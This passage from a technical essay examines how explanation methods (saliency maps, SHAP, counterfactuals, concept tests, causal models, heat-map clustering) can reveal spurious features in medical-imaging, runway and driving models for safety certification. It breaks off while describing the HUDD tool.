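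People with medical knowledge found the fault by reading the rule. The test score did not reveal it because the asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care. Nobody inspected the neural networks directly, but the researchers inferred that they must have learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected that pattern, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The hospitals never used the networks on patients, so the case shows only a potential for harm.

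In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients, 46 features and a death rate of 10.86%. They trained a model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the rest. The model adds up separate risk scores for each feature and for ten pairs of features, and a doctor can view each score as a graph. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which is more opaque. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which had gone unnoticed in the original project. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, but left this to further investigation.

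The pattern is right for some purposes. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) said that the model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know which patients will die given the care they normally receive, while a doctor deciding on admission wants to know which would die without it. The held-out test set measured how well the model did the insurer's task, and any better sample of past patients would have measured the same thing.

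### Models that recognised where an image came from

In the asthma case, the data accurately recorded what had happened. More often, a spurious feature gets into the data because developers combined several sources. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University, three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Mount Sinai had more seriously ill patients, and the program that labelled its images also marked cases as positive more readily.

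A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two systems combined, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. Its AUC was also lower on each of the two systems alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

A model can have a lower AUC on both halves of a test set than on the whole because AUC compares every positive image with every negative one. Since the hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, roughly three-quarters of those pairs matched a positive image from Mount Sinai with a negative one from NIH. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a model that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate and achieved an AUC of 0.861.

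They then trained a network to recognise the hospital from the image, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network did not need the token. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

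To test whether the pneumonia model used the hospital an image came from as a cue, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on internal test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The internal rise is strong evidence that the model used the hospital as a cue. The fall at Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

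Restricting a model to one hospital would not necessarily remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers discovered this only by looking through the images by hand.

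The COVID-19 models of 2020 were a more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reconstructed how several well-cited teams had assembled their data. Their first dataset combined negative images from an NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays made before the pandemic with positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites. The second dataset was meant to be cleaner, with both kinds of image from the Valencia region of Spain, but they still came from separate collections.

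In the taxiway example, the spurious feature did not match the correct answer in 400 test images. The Spanish test set could not contain any image in which the collection did not match the diagnosis, so sorting the results by collection would not have revealed the bias.

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) gives a fuller account of the same study, which appeared in a journal in 2021. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on its held-out test images and 0.76 on the second dataset. For networks trained on the second dataset and tested on the first, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The advantage over guessing shrank by about half in the first case and about 60% in the second. Nine other designs, including three that other teams had built for COVID-19, showed a similar gap, which suggests that the data caused it rather than a particular kind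 of network.

The test on the other dataset exposed the fault, and explanation methods then suggested possible causes. Saliency maps highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders, as well as the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The positive image's marker raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 in the negative image from about one in a million to about even odds. The negative image's marker had a smaller effect, and the estimate for the positive image stayed at about 99%. Both changes were far larger than those from almost all of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. The researchers found the same dependence on the markers when they repeated the test on a random sample of images.

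The researchers knew about the markers, but cropping the images to remove most of the text and retraining the model did not improve its performance on the other dataset. They thought this was probably because the images contained many redundant shortcuts and the retrained model used others. Training on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and period raised the AUC on external images from 0.70 to 0.80, although this training set was about a twentieth of the size. The saliency maps still showed some attention to shortcuts.

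The pneumonia models date from the 1990s and 2018, and the COVID-19 models from the first months of the pandemic, so their error rates don't show what a network can do today. But the same mechanism can still affect newer networks, because it depends on how people collect and divide the data.

### A landing system in 2026

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) examined a network that locates the four corners of a runway. They argue that test data alone cannot readily show whether a model has learned a general method or relies on spurious correlations, so they looked at the features inside the network.

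Their images came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite-map services. On test images from these sources, the median error was 1.9 pixels. The researchers consider this typically acceptable, but warn that errors of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

They split the network's internal values into 512 recurring patterns and measured how often each appeared in images from each source. They classed patterns that appeared about equally often in all four sources as content, such as runway edges and threshold markings. They classed patterns that appeared mainly in some sources as style, such as a colour palette or a rendering artefact. The final layer relied about 82% on content and 18% on style, with a spread of about five percentage points between training runs.

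This case is weaker evidence than the medical ones, because nobody showed that the dependence on style caused a failure. The researchers also separated content from style at the median, so half of the patterns counted as style by definition. A spurious feature shared by all four sources would have counted as content. A second version of the network, trained from scratch, had nearly the same split (80% to 20%) but a median error of 3.2 pixels, so the split did not predict accuracy. The study does show that an aviation model with a good test score can depend measurably on the look of its image sources, which a certifier could not have learned from the score alone.

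### Whether external test data would have been enough

An engineer who prefers to judge models by their performance could object that these developers used the wrong test set, and that they would have found the problem by testing on data from other hospitals or airports, without having to explain the model's behavior.

This is largely right for the hospital study. Testing at Indiana indicated a problem, and the separate results for Mount Sinai and NIH would have done so without any new data. The experiment with pneumonia rates then gave evidence of the cause. Heat maps also pointed to the metal token, but the researchers could have reached their main conclusion without them.

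In the COVID-19 study, too, the first and most important step was testing the model on external data, where its performance fell. Such a fall has many possible causes, and developers need to know which one applies before they can repair the model. The external images might have been harder to classify, or the two collections might have defined a positive case differently. DeGrave and colleagues checked the second possibility by counting an external image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the gap in performance remained. They then used saliency maps and exchanged markers between images to identify particular features that the model used.

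DeGrave and colleagues warn that even external testing may be insufficient, because some shortcuts work on both the training data and the external data. In both of their datasets, men were more likely than women to be positive. Networks of the same design could recognise a patient's sex from the X-ray with an AUC above 0.94, including on external images. If the COVID-19 model used sex as a clue, its external test score would have overstated its ability to detect disease in the lungs. The researchers think the model probably did use sex, but they did not measure how much, so their warning rests more on a plausible mechanism than on a demonstrated case.

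The asthma rule is the clearest example of a bias that testing on external data would not have revealed. Data from any hospital that sent asthmatic patients to intensive care would have shown the same pattern, so the model would have passed. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube into the chest, so a model can score well in many hospitals by detecting the tube. It would then miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

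The applicant should have tested on untreated patients, but somebody would have had to suspect the tube to choose that test. An external dataset exposes a spurious feature only if the feature correlates differently with the right answer there. If the taxiway company photographs obstacles at twenty more airports with the same work lights, the new images will confirm the old result. An applicant can vary the conditions so widely that most accidental correlations no longer hold, but this is expensive when each condition requires another flight. Alternatively, it can find out what the model relies on and then collect the few hundred images needed to test that dependence.

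The second approach works only if the explanation reveals the dependence. Several teams whose COVID-19 models DeGrave discusses had examined those models with saliency maps before publication. Each team reported results for one to three X-rays, and none noted a shortcut.

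## Choosing a method that can answer the question

The developers of the COVID-19 models could hardly determine from a few saliency maps whether, across thousands of images, their models depended on anything outside the lungs. It helps to write down the question first and then check what kind of answer each explanation method produces.

Different questions about the taxiway detector that relies on the glow of a work light require different evidence. A developer who wants to know which part of one image raised the alarm needs a map showing how much each part of that image contributed. To learn whether the alarm would have gone off without the glow, the developer needs the model's output for the same scene without it. Determining whether the detector generally uses the glow requires evidence from many images. An investigator who asks why an aircraft hit an unlit crate needs an account of the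 events that led to the collision, covering the camera, the warning and the crew as well as the model.

### Models that people can read directly

An applicant may not need an explanation method if the model is inherently interpretable, meaning that its form is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches an output. A decision tree, for example, is a branching series of questions about the input. Delseny and colleagues point out that an engineer can explain one of its outputs just by listing the decisions on the path to it. The full tree can also serve as detailed requirements for the software, which restores much of the traceability that a neural network lacks. Other interpretable models include short lists of rules, additive models like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, and short equations fitted to the data by a search technique called symbolic regression.

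Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes how to train a rule-based model that stays short. The algorithm minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. On re-arrest data from Broward County, Florida, such an algorithm found the best list in less than a minute. The list had three rules about age, sex and earlier offences, and its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary system with more than 130 factors, which US courts used in bail and parole decisions.

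Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In Rudin's account, an explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original. Since it isn't, it must be wrong for some inputs (10% of them if it agrees with the original 90% of the time), and the user does not know which.

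Even close agreement does not show that the two models use the same features. Suppose someone explains a taxiway detector with the rule "it reports an obstacle when there is a glow". On the 10,000 test images described earlier, this rule would agree in 9,232 cases (92%) with the detector that uses only objects, even though that detector ignores the glow. Rudin makes the same criticism of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model containing race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

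Rudin also disputes the common belief that opaque models are more accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure, the difference is often small. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results to find and correct errors in the data. In the pneumonia study, the readable additive model did slightly better than the random forest. Rudin argues more generally that a finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one is simple. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it does not guarantee that an accurate one exists for a given task.

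The main objection to interpretable models concerns their performance on images. Cima and colleagues leave interpretable designs out of their survey for EASA because they assume that simple, transparent models could not perform well enough in the applications they consider. Delseny and colleagues list poor performance on complex, high-dimensional problems as a weakness of linear models, and say that combinations of trees are inefficient on images. A camera produces millions of brightness values, and no single value identifies a crate, so something has to compute meaningful features before a short list of rules can use them. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, recommend symbolic regression for scientific discovery, but they also write that black-box models outperform interpretable substitutes.

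For images, Rudin proposes the prototype network, which has an extra layer that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. The network bases its output on a weighted sum of the similarities. One such network classified a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resembled those of sparrows in the training data. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks that researchers derived them from. In a taxiway detector, a prototype showing only lit pavement would expose the bias at once. However, the earlier layers, which people cannot interpret, still determine what counts as similar. Cima and colleagues conclude that the prototypes give more insight into the model, but that nobody could work through its calculation by hand.

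Neither side has shown whether interpretable models can match black boxes in safety-critical vision. Cima and colleagues assume a performance gap without measuring it, and identifying a bird is a different task from locating a runway corner to within two pixels. Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which would produce the missing evidence. A stricter rule would ban the black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A certifier could easily adopt the reporting rule, and it would be most useful for systems that work from sensor readings or maintenance records, where Rudin's case is strongest.

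An interpretable model can still be biased, as the asthma pattern showed, but a doctor can see such a pattern and remove it.

### Maps of influence on one output

For an image network that is already trained, the quickest method is gradient-based saliency. Let S(x) be the network's score for "obstacle" on image x. Near a particular image x₀, the score behaves approximately like a linear formula,

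S(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

Each entry of w measures how strongly the score is affected by a tiny change in one pixel. Software can calculate all the entries in one backward pass through the network, much as it does during training, and display their sizes as a map.

The map shows sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose the score rises with the brightness of the glow up to a limit, and the glow in this image is well above that limit. Dimming the glow slightly would not change the score, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the glow would stop the alarm.

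Grad-CAM uses the network's internal feature maps, which are grids that record where in the image a learned pattern appears. If A_k is the k-th feature map, the method first calculates a weight α_k, the average of ∂S/∂A_k over all positions in the grid. The result is

map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k)

The maximum removes regions that lower the score, so the map shows only evidence for the output. The map is also coarse. In AlexNet, an early image network, the last feature maps have 13 × 13 cells for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell corresponds to about 17 pixels of the image's width. A map at that resolution could not separate the edge of a small crate from the light around it.

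Other methods change the image and observe the result. In occlusion, the developer slides a plain rectangle over the image and records how much the score falls at each position. In an example from Cima and colleagues, the estimated probability of a helicopter was 0.91 with the rectangle in one place and 0.99 in another. LIME greys out random combinations of image regions and fits a simple linear model g to the outputs by minimising L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g approximates the network f near the image, π defines "near", and Ω measures how complicated g is. Researchers used LIME to discover that a small classifier built to tell dogs from wolves was using the snow in the background.

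That discovery was easy because the snow and the animal occupied different parts of the image. A map cannot separate the proper feature from the spurious one when they overlap. Rudin points out that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". An applicant who presents only the map for the correct answer may therefore give a certifier false confidence. Some kinds of map also fail more basic tests of whether they depend on the trained weights.

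### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the features of an input, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline, a reference input in which the features are absent. For a set of features F, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

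The sum covers every set S of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The formula gives the average change in the output when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

Suppose a small obstacle detector calculates an alarm score from two features. Let a be 1 if the image contains the outline of an object, which is the proper feature, and let b be 1 if it contains the glow of a work light, which is the spurious one. The score is

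f = 2a + 4b + 2ab

It is 0 for dark, empty pavement, 2 for an object alone, 4 for the glow alone and 8 for both. The following shares are for an image with both features, with dark, empty pavement as the baseline.

| Order of adding the features | Change from the object | Change from the glow |
|---|---|---|
| Object, then glow | 2 | 6 |
| Glow, then object | 4 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 5 |

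The object's share of 3 and the glow's share of 5 add up to the score of 8. They show that, for this image and this baseline, the glow affected the score and received more of the credit than the object. A developer looking for residual bias therefore has a strong reason to investigate.

The Shapley values do not show the developer what would happen without the glow. Removing it lowers the score from 8 to 2, a fall of 6, although its Shapley value is 5. The two numbers differ because removing the glow removes the whole 2ab term, while the method splits that term's value equally between the two features. A different detector with the score 3a + 5b would have the same Shapley values. If the alarm goes off above 2.5, the second detector finds an unlit object (score 3) and the first misses it (score 2), so the developer cannot use the Shapley values to tell the safe detector from the dangerous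 one.

The shares also depend on the baseline. If the engineer chooses lit, empty pavement instead, the glow is present in both the image and the baseline, so its share is 0 and the object receives all of the remaining 4 points. The explanation no longer shows that the detector depends on the glow, even though the detector is the same. A share of zero can also hide effects that cancel. With the score b − 2ab, the glow adds 1 when there is no object and subtracts 1 when there is one, so its share for an image with both is 0. The calculation also doesn't identify b as spurious, so somebody has to know that work lights don't cause obstacles.

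In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned this idea into SHAP, a widely used method for explaining models. They showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. These properties make the division of credit fair in a precise sense, but none of them concerns what happens when a feature changes in the world.

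SHAP usually replaces the single baseline with averages over the data, which can greatly change the share given to a spurious feature. Suppose a detector's score is 4a, so it ignores the glow. Half of the taxiway images show an obstacle, so the average score is 2. Among images with a glow, 96% show an obstacle, so the average is 3.84. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using averages like the second, which account for how features occur together. By that definition, the object's share in an image with both features is 1.08 and the glow's is 0.92, although the glow has no effect on the score. If the engineer instead assumes that the features are independent, which Lundberg and Lee allow as a simplification, the shares are 2 and 0. These shares are right for this detector, but calculating them requires scores for combinations that seldom occur in the data. An applicant who reports SHAP values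 should therefore state which kind of average they use.

The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because an image divided into 49 regions has about 560 trillion combinations of regions. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, so no efficient general method is known. Practical tools therefore estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

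### Changed inputs, concepts and internal patterns

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. Rudin's example is a refused loan that the bank would have granted if the applicant had owed $1,000 less. If x is the original input and y′ the output of interest, the method looks for a new input x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

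where d measures the size of the change. For the detector with the score 2a + 4b + 2ab, removing the glow stops the alarm and removing the object does not. This answers the safety question that the shares of 3 and 5 left open. For camera images, the smallest change that alters the output is often a faint pattern of noise that means nothing to a person, so developers have to restrict the search to realistic changes. Each counterfactual also covers only one input, and the smallest change may be different for the next.

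Concept-based methods measure whether a named property matters across many images. In the best-known one, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a developer who suspects the lighting collects pictures of lit and unlit pavement and runs them through the network. The developer then finds the direction v in the network's internal values that best separates the two groups. For each obstacle image x, the sensitivity to the concept is

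∇S(h(x)) · v

where h(x) stands for the internal values and ∇S for the gradient of the score with respect to them. The final result is the proportion of images in which this number is positive. If it is 0.9, moving the internal values towards "lit pavement" raises the obstacle score in nine images out of ten. The proportion does not reveal how large the increase is, so a trivial effect in every image would score 1.

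A developer must suspect that a concept matters before testing for it. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a helicopter whose rotor rests on a part with a similar triangular shape. A developer could use pictures of triangular objects to test whether the detector associates that shape with helicopters, but few people would have thought of this before seeing the mistake.

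Dictionary learning does not require a suspicion in advance. It describes the network's internal values h for each image as a combination of a few patterns from a long list, the dictionary. With patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, and strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, the algorithm minimises

‖h − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

over many images. The first term keeps the description accurate, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. Engineers then look at the images in which a pattern is strongest and try to name it. Valentin and colleagues obtained their 512 patterns for the runway network in this way. The method can bring up something nobody thought of, but a pattern may be present in the network without affecting the output. To find out, the developer has to suppress the pattern and measure what changes.

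### Causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and an equation that calculates each variable from its direct causes and a random term:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

In the taxiway data, arrows would run from "staged evening session" to "obstacle on the pavement" and to "work light on". Another arrow would run from the light to the glow, and one more from the glow to the detector's output.

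Such a model lets us distinguish observing a variable from setting it. Among images with a glow, 96% show an obstacle. If somebody switched the work lights on at random, the proportion of images with an obstacle would stay at 50%, because the lights do not cause obstacles. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the result of such an intervention as E[Y | do(X = x)], the average of Y when somebody sets X to x. Pearl ranks causal questions on three rungs: association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if we change something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this case). We cannot answer questions on the two higher rungs from data about association without further assumptions.

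Engineers can draw the arrows in a causal graph from their own knowledge, or use an algorithm that infers them from statistical dependence in the data, but both methods can go wrong. Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a causal interpretation is hard to obtain for any given machine-learning model and that the tools were still exploratory.

| Method | What it returns | A question it can address about the taxiway detector |
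|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The rules or equation themselves | Does any rule involve lighting? |
| Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM | A map of one image | Where in this image does the score react? |
| Shapley values | A share of one output for each feature | How much of the credit for this alarm goes to the glow? |
| Counterfactual | A changed input with a different output | Would this alarm have stopped without the glow? |
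| Concept test | The proportion of images in which a concept raises the score | Does lit pavement generally favour an alarm? |
| Dictionary learning | A list of recurring internal patterns | What has the network learned that nobody listed? |
| Causal model | Arrows and sizes of effects | How many more obstacles would it miss with the lights off? |

### Scoring methods against safety standards

In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) matched methods to questions in this way for the safety evidence for self-driving cars. They used the AMLAS guidance and three ISO documents on road vehicles (26262, 21448 and PAS 8800) to derive 19 criteria for what an explanation should contain. They sorted the criteria into seven stages of a system's life, from hazard identification to incident investigation.

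One criterion for hazard identification is that the output contains a directed causal path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. This criterion comes from ISO/PAS 8800, which describes how a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness, causing an AI error that can spread through the system. The other criteria at this stage are the size of the effect, control for confounding (a common cause behind two variables) and a list of triggering conditions. The criteria for incident investigation include locating the fault and separating its root cause from its symptoms.

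Priyadershi and colleagues scored six methods by the type of output they give, regardless of how well someone applies them. A method satisfies a criterion (2 points) if its output always contains what the criterion requires, partly satisfies it (1 point) if the output may contain it, and fails (0 points) if it cannot. On the causal path criterion, a structural causal model scores 2 because it consists of arrows, a counterfactual scores 1 because it shows one path at a time, and SHAP scores 0 because a ranked list has no arrows.

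| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Causal tracing is the second causal method in the study. It is different from a chain-of-causation trace, a short text generated by the driving model that gives an action, its target and a reason. The researchers class these traces as non-causal, despite their name, because they contain no causal graph and their reasons are only associations.

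For each stage, the researchers compared the best causal method with the best non-causal one:

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / (2 × number of criteria)

They call causal methods necessary at a stage if the gap between the best causal and best non-causal methods is at least 30%. At hazard identification, the structural causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual, scored 3, a gap of 62.5%. The gap was 50% at both data management and incident investigation. Causal methods only tied with others at safety requirements, verification and runtime monitoring, and the chain-of-causation trace outscored them at model development.

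The three results do not depend on the exact threshold, since any value up to 50% selects the same stages. They also hold if one score changes by one step, though the smallest gaps are then 50% for hazard identification, 37.5% for incident investigation and 33% for data management. But the researchers assigned all the scores themselves. They plan to have outside raters repeat the work and have promised to downgrade any verdict that the raters contest.

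Another limit of the scoring, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it doesn't measure whether a method's results are correct. A causal model whose arrows are all wrong would still satisfy the criterion for a causal path. The scores can still rule out a method that could never supply the evidence.

### What happened on real driving clips

The researchers tried three of the methods on a driving model that takes in camera images and produces a planned path and text. They used 1,996 real driving clips and added seven kinds of disturbance at several strengths: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor. This gave 79,840 rows of data. They repeated the analysis on ten different splits of the clips into training and test sets. The researchers all work for NVIDIA, which also supplied the driving model and the data.

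Each method returned the type of output that the scoring predicted. The researchers rightly call this a sanity check rather than a validation, because they derived the predictions from descriptions of the same methods. The content of the outputs was much less favourable to causal models.

At the strict statistical threshold the researchers chose, the structural causal model linked only three of the seven disturbances (brightness, darkness and noise) to a change in the planned path. The usual, looser threshold of 5% added fog. The model had no arrow to the path from motion blur, rain or the blocked sensor at any threshold tried. These disturbances did affect the path, so the missing arrows were errors. The researchers attribute them to the statistical test and to the way the table encoded the disturbances. In a real hazard analysis, a missing arrow from rain could lead an engineer to conclude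 that rain was harmless.

They also tried to train a system to name the root cause from signals further down the chain. It was right 30.4% of the time, while always naming the most common cause would have been right 30.8% of the time. The learned diagnosis was therefore no better than this fixed guess at incident investigation, even though the scoring clearly favours causal models for that task.

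SHAP did not do well either. The researchers used it to explain a separate model that predicted how far the path would deviate, but this model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the test data. When the path changed but the text did not, SHAP placed the actual disturbance among its top five features 52.9% of the time. In one such case, the car was approaching a stop signal at low speed, and extra brightness shifted the end of its path by about 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model's learned signal pointed to a symptom instead of the cause.

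The simplest analysis was the most successful. The researchers compared each disturbed clip with the clean original and found an effect for all seven disturbances. This comparison was an experiment, although they describe it as correlational. They added the disturbances themselves and left the rest of the clip alone, so the results are causal effects. A developer who can control the input may not need to infer a causal graph to learn whether a disturbance matters. The graph becomes useful when the developer needs to know the intermediate steps, or has only records of events that nobody controlled, as after an accident.

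### What counts as a cause

The verdicts on the three stages depend on Priyadershi and colleagues' explicit choice to read "cause" in Pearl's sense where a standard requires causal evidence. Under that reading, only a method that can answer questions about interventions can fully comply. Engineers also use the word to mean a well-reasoned account of how something happened. The standards describe the required outcome without prescribing a method, and the researchers concede that other readings would favour causal methods less.

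A good argument for the strict reading is that the purpose of finding a hazard's cause is to remove it, and a feature that merely accompanies the hazard may be useless for that. For example, taking away the work lights would not clear any crates from the taxiway.

But the strict reading does not justify treating every use of SHAP as purely associational. In the worked example, all four scores came from setting the detector's inputs and running it, which is an intervention on the model. Vinuesa and colleagues go further, describing SHAP as a way to identify causal importance in simulated fluid flows. The disagreement is partly about which system is under study. SHAP with a fixed baseline can provide causal evidence about what a model's output depends on, although a feature's share does not equal the effect of removing it. It cannot show why rain leads to late braking on a real road, because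 that causal chain also includes the weather, the camera and the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 describes this longer chain, while EASA's guidance on development explainability is mostly about the link between a model's inputs and outputs.

The gaps shrink quickly under a looser reading of "cause". The gap at hazard identification falls below 30% if the best non-causal method gains three points, and a two-point gain is enough at the other two stages. A method gains two points by satisfying one criterion it previously failed. The researchers tested a change of one step in one score, but a different reading of "cause" would change several scores at once.

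EASA appears to accept a looser reading, at least in its guidance on explanations for end users. It suggests describing how a system usually reasons, either by giving the logic, such as a causal relationship, or by listing the steps and the weight of each factor. A ranked list of weighted factors would fit the second option. However, the passage is about operational explainability, so it does not settle what a certifier should accept during development.

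If a certifier takes the looser view, structural causal models would be one option among several. An applicant could instead build the causal chain for a hazard analysis from engineering knowledge, use SHAP or saliency maps to suggest candidate causes, and test each link by experiment. The applicant would still have to specify what causes what, because a ranked list of features does not show this, and the certifier could ask for evidence for each link.

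## Searching a trained model for features it should not use

An applicant who does not know what to suspect can use explanations of many inputs to produce a short list of candidate features, and then test each candidate by experiment. The full search has seven steps:

1. State which features the model may use and which it may not.
2. Compute explanations for many inputs.
3. Group the explanations that resemble each other.
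4. Ask a domain expert to name what each group has in common.
5. Change the suspect feature, leave the rest of the input alone, and measure how the output changes.
6. Correct the fault in the data, the training or the model.
7. Verify the corrected model again.

EASA's *Concept Paper* lists people's limited ability to understand a model's behaviour among the main challenges of machine learning in aviation. This is why the grouping step is needed, since nobody can study ten thousand heat maps one at a time.

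### Stating what the model may use

People have to write the list of permitted features, because the data cannot supply it. In the taxiway images, an object's outline and the glow of a work light both predict an obstacle, and nothing in the images shows which one is spurious. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) makes the general point that two causal models can generate exactly the same data but differ in which feature will remain reliable in other settings.

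An engineer and an aerodrome inspector might permit the taxiway detector to use an object's outline, its texture and the line where it touches the pavement, and forbid it to use light sources, the time of day and anything at the border of the image. Shadows are harder to classify. A crate casts one whenever the sun shines, but a detector that relies on the shadow will miss crates under an overcast sky. The team could permit shadows on condition that the detector also works without them, which they can test.

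It helps to list the features the model should not use before anyone looks at an explanation, because an engineer who has already seen a heat map highlighting the edge of the taxiway can usually think of a plausible reason for the model to use it.

### Grouping heat maps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, a way to group explanations. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The researchers studied two image classifiers, a neural network and an older design that summarises small image regions statistically, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both scored very well on classes such as "horse".

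In horse photographs, the network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags before, although the collection was a standard benchmark.

The analysis begins with a heat map for every image in a class. A program shrinks the maps to the same small size and calculates how similar each pair is. It can store the similarities in a matrix W and compute

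L = D − W

where D is a diagonal matrix holding the row sums of W. If the maps fall into k groups with no similarity between groups, exactly k eigenvalues of L are zero. Real groups overlap slightly, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a clear jump. People then examine examples from each group.

For the older classifier's horse images, the method found four groups: a horse with its rider, a source tag in upright photographs, hurdles and other riding equipment, and a source tag in wide photographs. The tag probably formed two groups because its position in the heat map depends on the photograph's shape. This sensitivity to position is a weakness for other searches. The tag stays in a corner, but the glow of a work light could appear anywhere on the pavement, and its heat maps might then scatter over many groups.

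The analysis also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they checked heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so a program padded the borders of other images to make them square. In aeroplane images, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. When the researchers changed the padding method, the network's outputs changed strongly. A person reviewing the original photographs could not have found this feature, because the program added it later.

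### Grouping errors

Carmakers' suppliers have a related problem, because safety standards ask them to identify the situations in which a system fails. For one such supplier, IEE, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, built a tool called HUDD that groups only the images a network gets wrong. It computes heat maps for the network's internal layers instead of the pixels, and measures the distance between images a and b at one layer as

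√[ Σ (Hₐ − H_b)² ]

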